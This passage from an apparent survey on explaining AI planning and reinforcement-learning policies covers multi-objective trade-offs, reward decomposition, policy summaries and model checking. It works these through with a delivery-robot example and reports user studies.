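The yes-or-no variables rule out policies that choose at random. Randomising brings no advantage with a single cost function, but it can with several limits. Suppose someone in Building 1 wants an average of at most 14.5 minutes and at most 0.5 private areas. None of the three plans meets both limits, but a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the detour and the slow corridor does, since its value vector is (14.5, 0.1, 0.5). Steinmetz and colleagues exclude such policies because people generally prefer deterministic ones in practice. An office worker, for example,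 might not be satisfied with a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to intrude.

Instead of testing the sets one at a time, the program can first compute the value vectors of all Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, and then check each set by looking for a vector that meets its thresholds. This takes longer at the beginning, but the program can then produce an explanation in a fraction of a second, which would suit a user who wants to ask many questions in a row. Sukkerd and colleagues use less computation by finding only one alternative for each objective that the plan could improve.

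### Harder than planning

Steinmetz and colleagues also determined how hard it is to decide whether some policy satisfies a given set of properties. The answer depends on how the designer describes the problem. A list of all states is long, while a description by variables can be short and still stand for an enormous number of states. For two or more properties, the results are:

| Allowed policies | Problem given as a list of states | Problem described by variables |
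|---|---|---|
| Randomised | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| Deterministic | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take longer. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class.

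With a single property, the problem for deterministic policies described by variables is only EXP-complete, the same as ordinary planning under uncertainty. To check whether a delivery within 14 minutes is possible, one can compute the fastest policy and compare its expected time with 14 minutes. This does not work with two properties, because the fastest policy may be unsafe, the safest may be slow, and the policy that satisfies both limits may be neither the fastest nor the safest. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, for networks too large to write out in full.

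This supports the argument from the two buildings. Finding an optimal policy takes at most exponential time. If one could then identify the conflicts from the policy and its values in exponential time, even with the help of the model, the whole task would be in EXP, which is impossible unless EXP and NEXP are the same class. So a planner does not, in general, discover the conflicts while computing its policy.

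Explaining was also harder than planning in the experiments. Steinmetz and colleagues used 1,047 test problems, each with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. One group came from a company that stores incoming components in racks until its production lines need them. The properties in that group set a minimum probability of serving all the lines, a number of racks to keep free and a maximum expected number of moves between racks. Their best method found the complete explanation for 497 of the 1,047 problems, while an ordinary planner that only maximises the probability of reaching the goal solved 921.

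Allowing randomised policies raised the number of complete explanations from 497 to 609, still far below 921. So although requiring deterministic policies makes the problem harder in theory, most of the practical difficulty comes from having several properties. Computing the Pareto-optimal vectors in advance worked about as well as testing sets in some groups of problems but failed in others. In a search-and-rescue group, it solved none of the 75 problems because there were too many nearly identical vectors.

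Conflicts are easier to find in planning without uncertainty. Eifler and colleagues' best configuration found all conflicts in 1,026 of 1,517 problems when the budget was a quarter of the cost of achieving every goal, and in 580 when it was three quarters. A standard optimal planner that had to achieve every goal with no budget limit solved 828. Answering one specific question was considerably faster than finding every conflict, so it might be better for a system for end-users to look for conflicts only when a user asks a question.

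### Who names the properties?

These methods have the advantage of not needing weights, so a recipient can say "at most 14 minutes" without deciding what an office worker's privacy is worth. Because precise preferences are difficult to elicit, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, propose that users look at example plans, ask why a plan lacks some property they want, and revise their requests. But users still have to say which properties they want, and Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable set is a separate problem.

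A small change in a threshold can create a conflict. Suppose the recipient in Building 1 asks for 13.9 minutes instead of 14. Only the fast corridor meets this limit, so the program reports that the time limit conflicts with the limit of 0.2 collisions. Six more seconds would remove the conflict, but the recipient cannot know that. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest giving several thresholds for the same objective. With five thresholds for each of three objectives, and the option of leaving any objective out, there are 6³ = 216 sets to consider instead of 8. The search can skip many of them, but the user must choose 15 thresholds.

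Expressing the properties can also be difficult. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, write goals such as never taking the children shopping in a formal logic, which they consider unsuitable for lay people. They built a language-model translator, but switched it off in their user study so that all participants would work on the same task. Participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 ready-made goals, so the study does not show how well people can state their own.

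Even with the goals supplied, lay users in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions about them and asked only a narrow range, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a feature that suggests questions. In the main study, participants who had this feature took 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions. The 19 goals also produced 224 minimal conflicts, far more than a user would want to read. A system has to select the few that are relevant to the user's question, so the user still needs to have a question.

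Objectives that nobody names are a more serious problem. If the recipient in Building 1 asks only for at most 14 minutes and 0.2 collisions, the program finds no conflict, because the slow corridor satisfies both. The people in the private area would disagree, but the program can account for their privacy only if someone includes it among the properties.

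## Does it help to show or simplify the policy itself?

Length is one reason users fail to understand real policies. With 20 yes/no variables there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a full policy has a line for each. Reading one line per second without stopping would take about twelve days. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *TLdR*, call large policies "extremely hard for lay users to understand" and warn that merely presenting one can put people off using a system.

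A reader can skip every state that the policy never leads to, which helps a great deal but often not enough. For example, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a policy for ordering blood platelets that can reach about 5,200 of the model's 1,684,220 states, which is still more than anyone would want to read through.

The policy for Building 1 is short enough for anyone. Written out in full, including the final state, it has three lines:

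- At the start: take the detour.
- At the mouth of the corridor: go at half speed.
- At the recipient's door: hand over the package.

After reading this, the recipient can predict every move the robot will make, but still doesn't know whether the corridor would have saved five minutes or none. The policy has the same three lines in Building 2, where the detour is at least as good as the corridor on every objective. So making a policy easy to read does not by itself reveal the compromise.

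Each remedy may help people do one or more of three things: predict the next action, know the consequences (such as how often the robot hits something), or judge the compromise by comparing those consequences with those of other plans.

### Watching the agent

A user can watch the agent in a few selected situations instead of reading its policy. An early method of this kind is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. As Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a program records the agent over many runs and scores each state by its importance:

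I(s) = the largest Q(s, a) − the smallest Q(s, a), over all actions a

It then shows short clips around the most important states. A state's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. In Building 1, the start has an importance of 18 − 16 = 2. The corridor's mouth has an importance of 1, but the recordings would not show it because the robot never goes there by itself.

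This score can miss the decisions that matter most to an end-user. Suppose the designer lowers the weight of a private area from 3 to 1. The slow corridor's total falls to 14 + 1 + 1 = 16, the same as the detour's, and the start's importance falls to 0, even though the choice is still between a minute of the recipient's time and somebody's privacy. The score measures a gap in the weighted total, so the program is less likely to show a compromise the more evenly balanced it is.

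Summaries can also make different agents look the same. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents will probably have many important states in common, and that if they act alike in those states, their summaries may look similar even when one agent is far more capable overall.

Septon and colleagues tested whether people can work out an agent's priorities from such clips. In one experiment, simulated cars received rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to decide which one the car prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. One car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips identified this preference 26% of the time, and those who watched randomly sampled clips 18% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The groups were small,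 so these figures are imprecise, but there is no sign that the clips helped with this car.

HIGHLIGHTS did better in a second experiment, with the game Pacman, where its clips led to significantly more correct answers than random clips did. In both experiments, charts that split the action values by type of reward (covered in the next section) helped more than either kind of clip.

The Pacman agents also show why behaviour is an unreliable guide to weights. With no special weighting, an agent concentrates on eating normal pills because the labyrinth contains so many of them, although each earns less than a power pill or a ghost. Septon and colleagues had to study the action values and watch several full games before they could say what each of their own agents preferred. Likewise, a robot may take many detours because its designer gave privacy a high weight, or because most of the corridors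 in the building are private.

### Describing the behaviour in words

Text summaries can spare users from having to interpret video clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converted 50 runs of an agent into written descriptions of what the agent saw and did, then used a language model to summarise them. In a user study, 192 participants compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos of agents that had to unlock a door. About three quarters thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

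The participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos. This tested whether they could recognise the behaviour, which is close to predicting it. Those given the text did not do significantly better on any of the three questions than those given the HIGHLIGHTS videos, although they felt more confident on one. People's preference for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that they understand more.

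Some participants also liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and that the summary gave the reason. But the language model had only records of observations, actions and accumulated rewards, not the agent's calculations, so it had to infer any reasons from behaviour, much as a viewer would. Six experts confirmed most of the points in the summaries, but they too had only watched videos.

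### Teaching people to predict

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) teaches the policy in lessons, with demonstrations, tests and feedback. The method assumes learners infer the weights from the robot's behaviour. If the robot chooses one route over another, the chosen route's weighted cost can't be higher. In Building 1, as the previous section showed, someone who sees the robot take the detour can conclude that a private area counts for at least as much as a minute. Each further demonstration can rule out more weights. However, learners can only draw these conclusions if they know the value vectors of the routes the robot did not take.

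Narayan's participants saw the whole map, so they could count what each alternative involved. In one task, a taxi robot had to deliver a package on a four-by-three grid, with a penalty for each step and each muddy square. Earlier learners had often wrongly thought that mud carried a smaller penalty than two extra steps, so they expected the robot to drive through it.

The study compared three ways of practising. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third had to find and correct the error in a wrong path. Afterwards all 39 participants predicted paths on new maps, and 30 of them returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions, how much they remembered, how helpful they found the tests or how taxing they found the learning.

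Both groups that wrote explanations improved between the two tests, while the control group got slightly worse. Narayan considers this promising, but with only 8 to 12 people returning in each group, it could easily be chance. The difference between the two tasks was much clearer, with participants predicting worse in the one with a skateboard, where the costs were more closely balanced. If this holds generally, people learn a robot's priorities least well when the tradeoff is close.

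The experiment tested only prediction. Narayan replaced the mud with yellow squares so that participants would not rely on their expectations about mud. This was sensible for measuring what they learned from the robot, but it also left them with no preferences of their own for judging its route.

### Grouping states

Another approach is to group states that are similar for the reader's purposes. Topin and Veloso's 2019 paper on policy-level explanations represents an agent's behaviour as a graph whose nodes are these groups and whose edges give the probabilities of moving between them.

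The flight example shows how grouping states can hide differences between them. Suppose we put the two cells in the left-hand column into one group called "blown off course". The aircraft visits the lower cell 0.2 times on average and the upper one, beside the airport, 0.45 times. It moves straight to the airport with probability 0.8 from the upper cell, but never from the lower one. For the group, the probability is (0.45 × 0.8) / 0.65, or about 0.55. This average is correct for the group but wrong for an aircraft in either cell. A pilot would mind the error, though a passenger who wants a general idea of the flight may not.

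Sreedharan and colleagues reduce the policy to landmarks and the order in which they occur. A landmark is a fact that must become true on every successful run. Their example is a trip to an airport with many possible delays. Instead of the full policy, the traveller sees a list of the first station, the shuttle station, the airport, the gate and the plane. In one group of test problems, the method reduced an average of 3,973 reachable states to about six landmarks.

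Some landmarks are necessary for the task, and others are necessary only under the chosen policy. Every traveller has to reach the airport, but boarding a taxi is a landmark only if the policy always uses one. Comparing a list of the task's landmarks with a list of the policy's would show a user where the planner had a choice. In Building 1, passing through the public areas is a landmark of the policy but not of the task, so there must be another way to deliver the package. The lists don't show how long that alternative takes or whom it disturbs.

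Sreedharan and colleagues showed people a policy and asked them to summarise it by choosing four of 13 facts. The 41 participants who passed questions about the policy chose landmarks in 125 of 164 cases. Only five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks, so random choices would have included far fewer. The result supports landmarks as a natural way to summarise a policy, but the study did not test whether readers of such a summary can predict actions, know the consequences or judge the compromise.

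### Who does what, and in which order

Policies for teams of robots are harder to follow because each robot acts on its own information. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a run of such a team in a diagram. Each node shows a task and the robots that complete it, and arrows show which tasks come before others. For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had eight nodes, while separate graphs for each robot had 534 in total.

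The comparison somewhat favors the smaller diagram, because that diagram describes one run while the 534 nodes cover 100 runs, all of which produced different diagrams in this problem. Participants in the user study therefore saw the three most frequent plans with their probabilities, as a table of tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks.

Twenty participants used both kinds of summary and correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions with the new one and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference. The questions were about whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to do so, and whether one task always had to come before another. These test knowledge of what the team will do, and none were about whether a different division of labour would have been faster or safer.

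A second study, with 21 participants, tested a new way of answering questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it in a given situation and what they do next. For all three types of question, participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new explanations than with those from a simpler method.

Answers to "why not" questions don't explain a compromise, although they may look as if they do. If a user asks why two robots don't complete task C when only task A is done, the answer may be that they first need to complete task B. Boggess and colleagues find this answer by comparing the situation with runs of the same policy in which the robots did complete C. The user learns under what conditions the policy leads to C, but not what the team would gain or lose under another policy.

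### Asking what a policy will lead to

A model checker is a program that calculates whether, or with what probability, a system has a property that the user specifies. It can answer questions about consequences without the user reading any of the policy. Once the policy is fixed, each state has only one action, so only chance remains. The probability p of reaching a bad state within k steps is 1 in the bad states themselves. For any other state it is 0 if k = 0, and otherwise

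pₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

COOL-MC, the tool in Gross's study, builds only the part of the model that the policy can reach. It begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. A standard model checker then calculates the probabilities. If the full model is small enough, the checker can also find the best and worst probabilities that any policy could achieve, by taking the largest or smallest result over all actions instead of following the policy's action.

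Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, did both for a model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Under the trained policy, a patient has an 87.51% probability of survival. The highest probability possible under any policy is also 87.51%, and the lowest is 63.3%. Survival is the model's only objective, so no other policy in the model would do better.

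A doctor might also want to spare patients severe organ failure. The highest probability of surviving without ever entering one of the states with the worst organ-failure scores is 46.67%. But the policy that achieves this may have a lower overall survival rate, and calculating the best result for each goal separately doesn't show how much overall survival a patient would have to give up for a better chance of surviving without severe organ failure.

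The analysis also found a weakness that the survival figure did not show. In 93.4% of states, the input with the most influence on the policy was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy largely continues earlier dosing instead of responding to the patient's condition, and might fail where earlier dosing is less closely related to that condition. This finding is valuable to a designer but has limited use for an end-user because, as Baier and colleagues point out, knowing which inputs influenced an action does not explain how the action contributes to the long-term objective.

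### Platelets and two kinds of risk

The platelet policy is a better test because a blood bank has two aims that can conflict. Platelets last about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The designer combined waste and shortages in one penalty, with a missing unit counting five times as much as an expired one. COOL-MC checked them separately and found that, within 200 steps, the trained policy has a 2.9% probability of running out completely and a 1.1% probability of filling the store to capacity.

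These figures are much more informative than a total penalty, though they need some care. The model takes two steps per day, so 200 steps are 100 days. A full store is only a warning sign of waste, since platelets can also expire in a half-empty one. Another query showed that in about half of the cases in which the bank ran out, stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so a low-stock alarm set at that level would not have warned staff.

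Suppose the manager asks whether the 2.9% is necessary to avoid waste. For the full model, Gross reports a best shortage probability of about 3 in 10 billion and a best full-store probability of zero. If one policy achieves both, the trained policy was simply trained badly, and there is no compromise to explain. If the two figures come from different policies, the risks may well conflict. The zero alone proves little, because a bank that never ordered anything would also achieve it. The manager knows the policy's consequences but cannot tell which explanation is right.

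Gross came closer to an answer by changing the policy. Wherever it ordered 14 units, he substituted an order of 6 and recalculated both probabilities. The shortage risk fell from 2.9% to 2.87% and the full-store risk from 1.05% to 1.03%, so the larger orders were evidently not reducing shortages by accepting a higher risk of a full store. Comparing the two policies revealed this lack of a trade-off, but the comparison covers only one alternative, and the manager would have to know which one to ask for.

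Neither of Gross's studies involved users. They show that a program can calculate a policy's consequences, but not whether a doctor or manager would understand the results or make better decisions with them.

### When reading is enough

If a policy has few states, people can predict what the robot will do just by reading it. An office worker in Building 1 who only wants to know whether the robot will pass their desk can find out from the first of the three lines.

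The policy and its value can also be enough to judge the plan when there is a single objective in a familiar unit. Suppose a passenger cares only about arriving early and trusts the model. The fastest policy takes 2.45 units of time on average, and the passenger doesn't need to see alternatives because none is faster. The policy and its value are no longer enough if the passenger also cares about the thunderstorm on the direct route.

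An expert who knows the alternatives can judge more from the same text. A caretaker who has worked in Building 1 for years knows that the corridor crosses a private area and that driving through it at half speed is only slightly quicker than the detour. When the caretaker reads "take the detour", they can fill in much of the missing comparison from memory, and they would not confuse the building with Building 2. But even they are unlikely to know how often a robot would hit something in the corridor at full speed, especially if no robot has ever driven through it that fast.

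## Does it help to split the value by objective?

The caretaker can judge the detour because they remember what the corridor would involve. A program can give other people some of that knowledge by breaking down the value of a decision. Minimal sufficient explanations list the few outcomes that contribute most to the value of the recommended action. Reward decomposition compares two actions objective by objective.

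### The fewest terms that justify an action

An early approach was to explain a decision by its most important variable. While working on an assistant for training power-plant operators, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues noticed that an expert's explanations always began with the variable that mattered most in the current situation (*Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, 2008). One of their rules finds this variable by changing each variable in turn and measuring how much the value changes. In a sample of 30 states, the program's choices generally agreed with the expert's. But naming one variable doesn't explain a tradeoff between two objectives.

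Khan and colleagues allow several reasons. They start from the identity in the second section, in which the value is a sum of terms, each an expected number of visits x multiplied by a reward r. An explanation E is a selection of these terms, with the value

V(E) = Σ xᵢ · rᵢ (terms in E) + Σ xⱼ · r_min (terms left out)

Here r_min is the lowest possible reward for the objective, so the formula gives every term left out of the explanation its lowest possible reward. An explanation is sufficient if V(E) is still higher than the value of every other action, and minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer terms. To find a minimal sufficient explanation, the program calculates how much each term would add to V(E), xᵢ · (rᵢ − r_min), and includes terms from the largest gain down until V(E) exceeds the value of the second-best action. A suboptimal action has no sufficient explanation, because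 V(E) can't exceed the value of the action being explained.

The program then puts each selected term into one of three sentence templates:

1. The action is the only one likely to lead to the outcome about x times, which is higher (or lower) than for any other action. The program uses this when the recommended action differs from the next one by at least a factor of two.
2. The action is likely to lead to the outcome about x times, which is as high (or low) as for any other action. This covers smaller leads.
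3. The action is likely to lead to the outcome about x times.

The resulting explanations are short. In the course-advising model, one term was enough in 134 cases and two in the other 48. One explanation for recommending a pair of computer science courses is that they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The handwashing model has up to 19 terms, but the explanations for 382 randomly generated starting states needed two to six.

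Explanations needed more terms when the best two actions were close in value. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best one when one term was enough, and 81% as much when the explanation needed two. Khan and colleagues also prove that the explanation stays the same if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them, so it avoids one of the problems with raw values.

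### What a sufficient explanation leaves out

Suppose a student has to choose between two pairs of courses, A and B. The model gives a reward of 100 for completing requirement 1, 50 for completing requirement 2 and nothing for missing either:

| Courses | Chance of requirement 1 | Chance of requirement 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90 + 25 = 115 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.95 | 30 + 47.5 = 77.5 |

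The lowest reward is 0, so terms left out of the explanation add nothing. The term for requirement 1 is worth 90, which is more than 77.5, so the program stops there. The student reads that A is likely to complete requirement 1 about 0.9 times, more than any other action. This proves that A has the higher value, but the student doesn't learn that B would nearly double their chance of completing requirement 2. If requirement 2 is worth more than four thirds as much to them as requirement 1, they should choose B.

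Students who tried the system often wanted to know why one action was better than another, so Khan and colleagues added a comparison. The program reports the terms it selected for the recommended action with their values for the other action. In our example, the student would learn that B has only a 0.3 chance of completing requirement 1. The comparison would still leave out requirement 2, because it was not among the selected terms.

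The worst-case rule is also more likely to remove disadvantages than advantages, as Building 1 shows. Suppose the robot can have at most one collision on any route. With no terms selected, the formula gives the detour penalties of 15 for time, 10 for a collision it treats as certain and 3 for a private area, a total of 28. Selecting "no collision", which has a probability of 0.9, reduces the total to 19. Selecting "no private area" as well reduces it to 16, which is lower than the corridor's 18, so the explanation is complete.

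The recipient therefore reads about safety and privacy but not about the 15 minutes. No route in the building takes longer, so the worst-case assumption already includes the 15 minutes, and selecting them for the explanation would add nothing. In general, if the recommended action always gets the lowest possible reward on an objective, that objective never appears in the explanation.

Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a shorter version of the work, that the method can't justify the transition probabilities or the rewards. A sufficient explanation proves only that an action is best under the designer's weights, not under the end-user's.

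### One action value per objective

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping a separate action value Q_c(s, a) for each type of reward c. In a strategy game, for instance, damage to enemies and damage to allies could be two types, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests. The separate values add up to the ordinary action value. To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, one subtracts them type by type:

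Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁ and a negative one a disadvantage. With costs, one subtracts the other way round. In Building 1, the comparison at the start is:

| Weighted cost | Time | Collisions | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 15 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Enter the corridor | 14 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Advantage of the detour | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

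In Building 2, the last row would be 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the separate values distinguish the two buildings, which the ordinary values did not. This improvement probably explains why charts of such values helped participants in Septon and colleagues' study identify what an agent prioritised.

The figures are still in units of weighted cost, so a reader has to divide the cost of 3 by the weight of 3 to recover the count of one private area. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by storing the expected totals of tactical features separately from the weights. A robot that did the same could show the recipient the expected number of minutes, collisions and private areas.

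A chart with many bars can be too much to take in. The reward function for one agent that plays the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a shorter explanation. First, they add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, summed over the types with a negative Δ_c

The explanation then contains the fewest advantages whose sum is greater than d. To show that it needs all of them, it also contains the fewest disadvantages whose total size is greater than

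v = the sum of the selected advantages − the smallest of them

For the detour, d is 1, and the advantage of 3 on privacy outweighs it. With only one advantage selected, v is 3 − 3 = 0, so the explanation also has to include a disadvantage, the extra minute. In the course example, A has an advantage of 90 − 30 = 60 on requirement 1 and a disadvantage of 47.5 − 25 = 22.5 on requirement 2. The explanation includes both, so the student sees the disadvantage that Khan and colleagues' method would have left out. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods treat the remaining terms. Khan and colleagues assume the worst about them and don't present the negative reasons, whereas reward decomposition uses the values the agent predicted.

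However, the selection can still leave out some disadvantages. Suppose A also means a heavier workload, which the designer counts as a disadvantage of 5. Requirement 1 still outweighs both disadvantages together (60 against 27.5), and v is still 0, so either disadvantage alone exceeds it. The program breaks ties in favour of larger disadvantages, so it keeps requirement 2 and leaves out the workload, which a student with a part-time job might care about most. Since the selection depends on the designer's weights, it omits what the designer thought unimportant, and the full chart is better for a user who disagrees with those weights.

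### Every objective needs the same plan

Learning the best value for each objective separately and adding the results can give a total that no plan achieves. The hybrid reward architecture, an earlier method for speeding up learning, adds values this way. In Building 1, it would score the corridor at 10 for time (10 minutes at full speed), 1 for collisions (0.1 expected at half speed) and 3 for privacy. The total of 14 is lower than the detour's 16, so the robot would enter the corridor. But no plan takes 10 minutes with only 0.1 expected collisions. At the corridor's entrance the robot would have to choose one speed, and even the better choice gives a total of 18.

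Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this kind of error in a small grid world. An agent directly below a treasure kept moving into a wall instead of collecting it. Collecting the treasure would have ended the game. The agent's separate value for gold was calculated as if it could stay in the game and fetch some gold, and its value for treasure as if it could still collect the treasure later. No single course of action matched this combination of assumptions.

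Their own method first finds the action a⁺ with the best total in the next state, and then uses it to update the value of every type:

a⁺ = the action with the highest Σ Q_c(s′, a), summed over all types c

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough, each Q_c converges to the correct value under the optimal policy. In a spacecraft-landing game, the separate values showed that shaping rewards for speed and distance largely determined the agent's decisions near the landing pad, while the crash penalty had hardly any influence. The designer could not have seen this from the total. However, a bar labelled "shaping" would mean little to a passenger.

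### The decision after this one

Because every objective uses the same a⁺, the value of entering the corridor assumes that the robot then drives at half speed. A recipient who compares the two actions at the start therefore sees that the corridor would save one minute, but not that it could save five at full speed.

A one-step comparison can even hide a conflict completely. Suppose the corridor took one minute longer at either speed. Half speed would still be the better choice at the mouth, with a total of 19 against 20 for full speed. The detour would take the same 15 minutes as entering the corridor and driving at half speed, have the same expected collisions and avoid the private area. The chart would show no disadvantage of the detour, although the robot would arrive four minutes earlier by driving through the corridor at full speed.

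This doesn't affect planning, because one-step comparisons are enough to find the lowest weighted total, as in the optimality check from the first section. But a user with different weights would often want the robot to take different actions after the first one.

Suppose a recipient agrees with the designer about privacy but thinks a collision is only as bad as two minutes' delay, not ten. For this person the plans have the following costs:

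- Detour: 15 + 0.2 + 0 = 15.2
- Corridor at half speed: 14 + 0.2 + 3 = 17.2
- Corridor at full speed: 10 + 1.2 + 3 = 14.2

The recipient would be better off with the fast corridor than with the detour. But the comparison at the start contains only the detour and the slow corridor, so they would conclude that the detour suits them.

A one-step comparison can prove that a user would prefer another plan. For example, the recipient from the first section, who counts a private area as half a minute, can conclude that the corridor would suit them better, because the robot could follow the plan in the comparison. But a comparison at the start alone can't prove that no other plan would suit them better.

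A user could also look at the action values at the corridor's mouth, where full speed saves four minutes compared with half speed. Adding the minute saved at the start gives the full five minutes. In general, the difference between two plans on any objective is the sum of the one-step differences along the alternative plan, each multiplied by how often that plan visits the state where it occurs. But to add them up, the user has to know the alternative plan and look up action values in states that the robot may never visit.

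Sukkerd and colleagues write that reward decomposition explains the tradeoffs of each individual action, whereas they explain the tradeoffs of a whole policy by comparing it with alternative policies.

### When one step is enough

At the mouth of the corridor, speed is the only decision left, so the user can see the whole tradeoff by comparing the two action values objective by objective. Half speed takes four minutes longer and has 0.5 fewer expected collisions. The comparison is also enough in longer problems if the later decisions don't affect any objective the user cares about.

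One-step comparisons also suit people who can change one action and then hand control back. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) describes a human operator who receives recommendations for the traffic lights at a junction and decides whether to follow or override each one. If the system returns to its usual policy after an override, the comparison should assume that policy for the later steps. The same applies to a caregiver who skips a single handwashing prompt. One-step comparisons don't suit the recipient in Building 1 if they can choose both the robot's route and its speed.

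### Longer comparisons

Some recent methods show more of the future but still assume that the agent follows the same policy after its first action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* further splits the separate values by time step. In one example, a taxi can go south or east, then follows the same policy in either case. If it goes south, it will most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first. This describes the choice much better than two total values would, and a passenger could have an opinion about the risk of running out of fuel.

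Gozlan and Goldman build a tree of possible futures by sampling actions from the agent's policy, then compare two paths through it. The main path takes the most frequent action at every step. The alternative path takes the second most frequent action first and the most frequent action at every later step. In Building 1, if the policy sometimes chose full speed, the tree could include a full-speed branch. The alternative path would still go through the corridor at half speed, because the policy chooses half speed more often.

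Changing the weights afterwards has a similar limitation. Ide and colleagues let analysts apply different tactical priorities to the same expected totals. They estimated these totals from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League, so new weights rescore what players did next in those matches but don't predict how a team with different priorities would have played. Likewise, if the recipient lowers the weight of a collision from 10 to 2, the corridor's score falls from 18 to 17.2, but the new score still assumes half speed.

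In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to explaining single actions. They imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of its users' queries. Each choice may be reasonable, and only the frequency needs explaining. They class reward decomposition among the methods that explain one action at one moment. They propose defining a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a whole policy. For an office worker in Building 1, this number could measure how strongly the robot tends to choose routes past their desk. The proposal defines what to explain but does not yet provide a new method for explaining it.

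To see the five minutes in Building 1, the recipient needs a comparison in which the robot also changes its later actions. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that lets users ask about several actions in a row, for example why an agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program raises the values of the actions in the question, derives a new policy from them and simulates both the new policy and the original. It then lists the consequences that differ. One version simulates only the most likely course of events under each policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* criticises this because it can miss much of what might happen. In Building 1, for example, that version would leave out a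 collision with a probability of 0.1.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make such questions easier to ask. One model rewrites the reward function so that it returns each component separately. Users can then ask in ordinary language what would happen if the agent kept to a different action for some time, acted more cautiously or followed a different rule. In the test system, which controls the water levels in connected tanks, a user might ask what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the learned policy. A language model writes the code for the controller and a simulator runs it. Kim and colleagues note that users can compare the separate rewards of the two policies, which would let them compare whole plans objective by objective.

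The system matched 96.7% of test questions to the right kind of explanation, which is encouraging for people who know what they want to ask. But the recipient in Building 1 would still have to think to ask about full speed, and neither the policy nor the one-step comparison at the start gives them a reason to do so.

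## How can a planner state the compromise it made?

The recipient in Building 1 has no reason to ask about taking the corridor at full speed, so the planner has to present that option unprompted. Sukkerd and colleagues designed a planner that does this. For each objective, it searches for another complete plan that would improve that objective, then describes what the user would gain and lose by switching. If no such plan exists, it reports that the objective is already at its best value.

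### Why a comparison?

Comparisons fit the questions people ask about plans. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In the plans, a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and 151 (90%) asked why the plan did one thing rather than another.

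The instructions partly explain this figure, because for the second and third animations, participants could ask only about decisions in the plan. But they could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were still "why" questions.

Most participants didn't name the alternative they were comparing the plan with. In 75 questions, they asked only why the plan included an action. They named a different action that they had expected in only 35. Leaving out the alternative can make a question ambiguous. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which somebody asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that this was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

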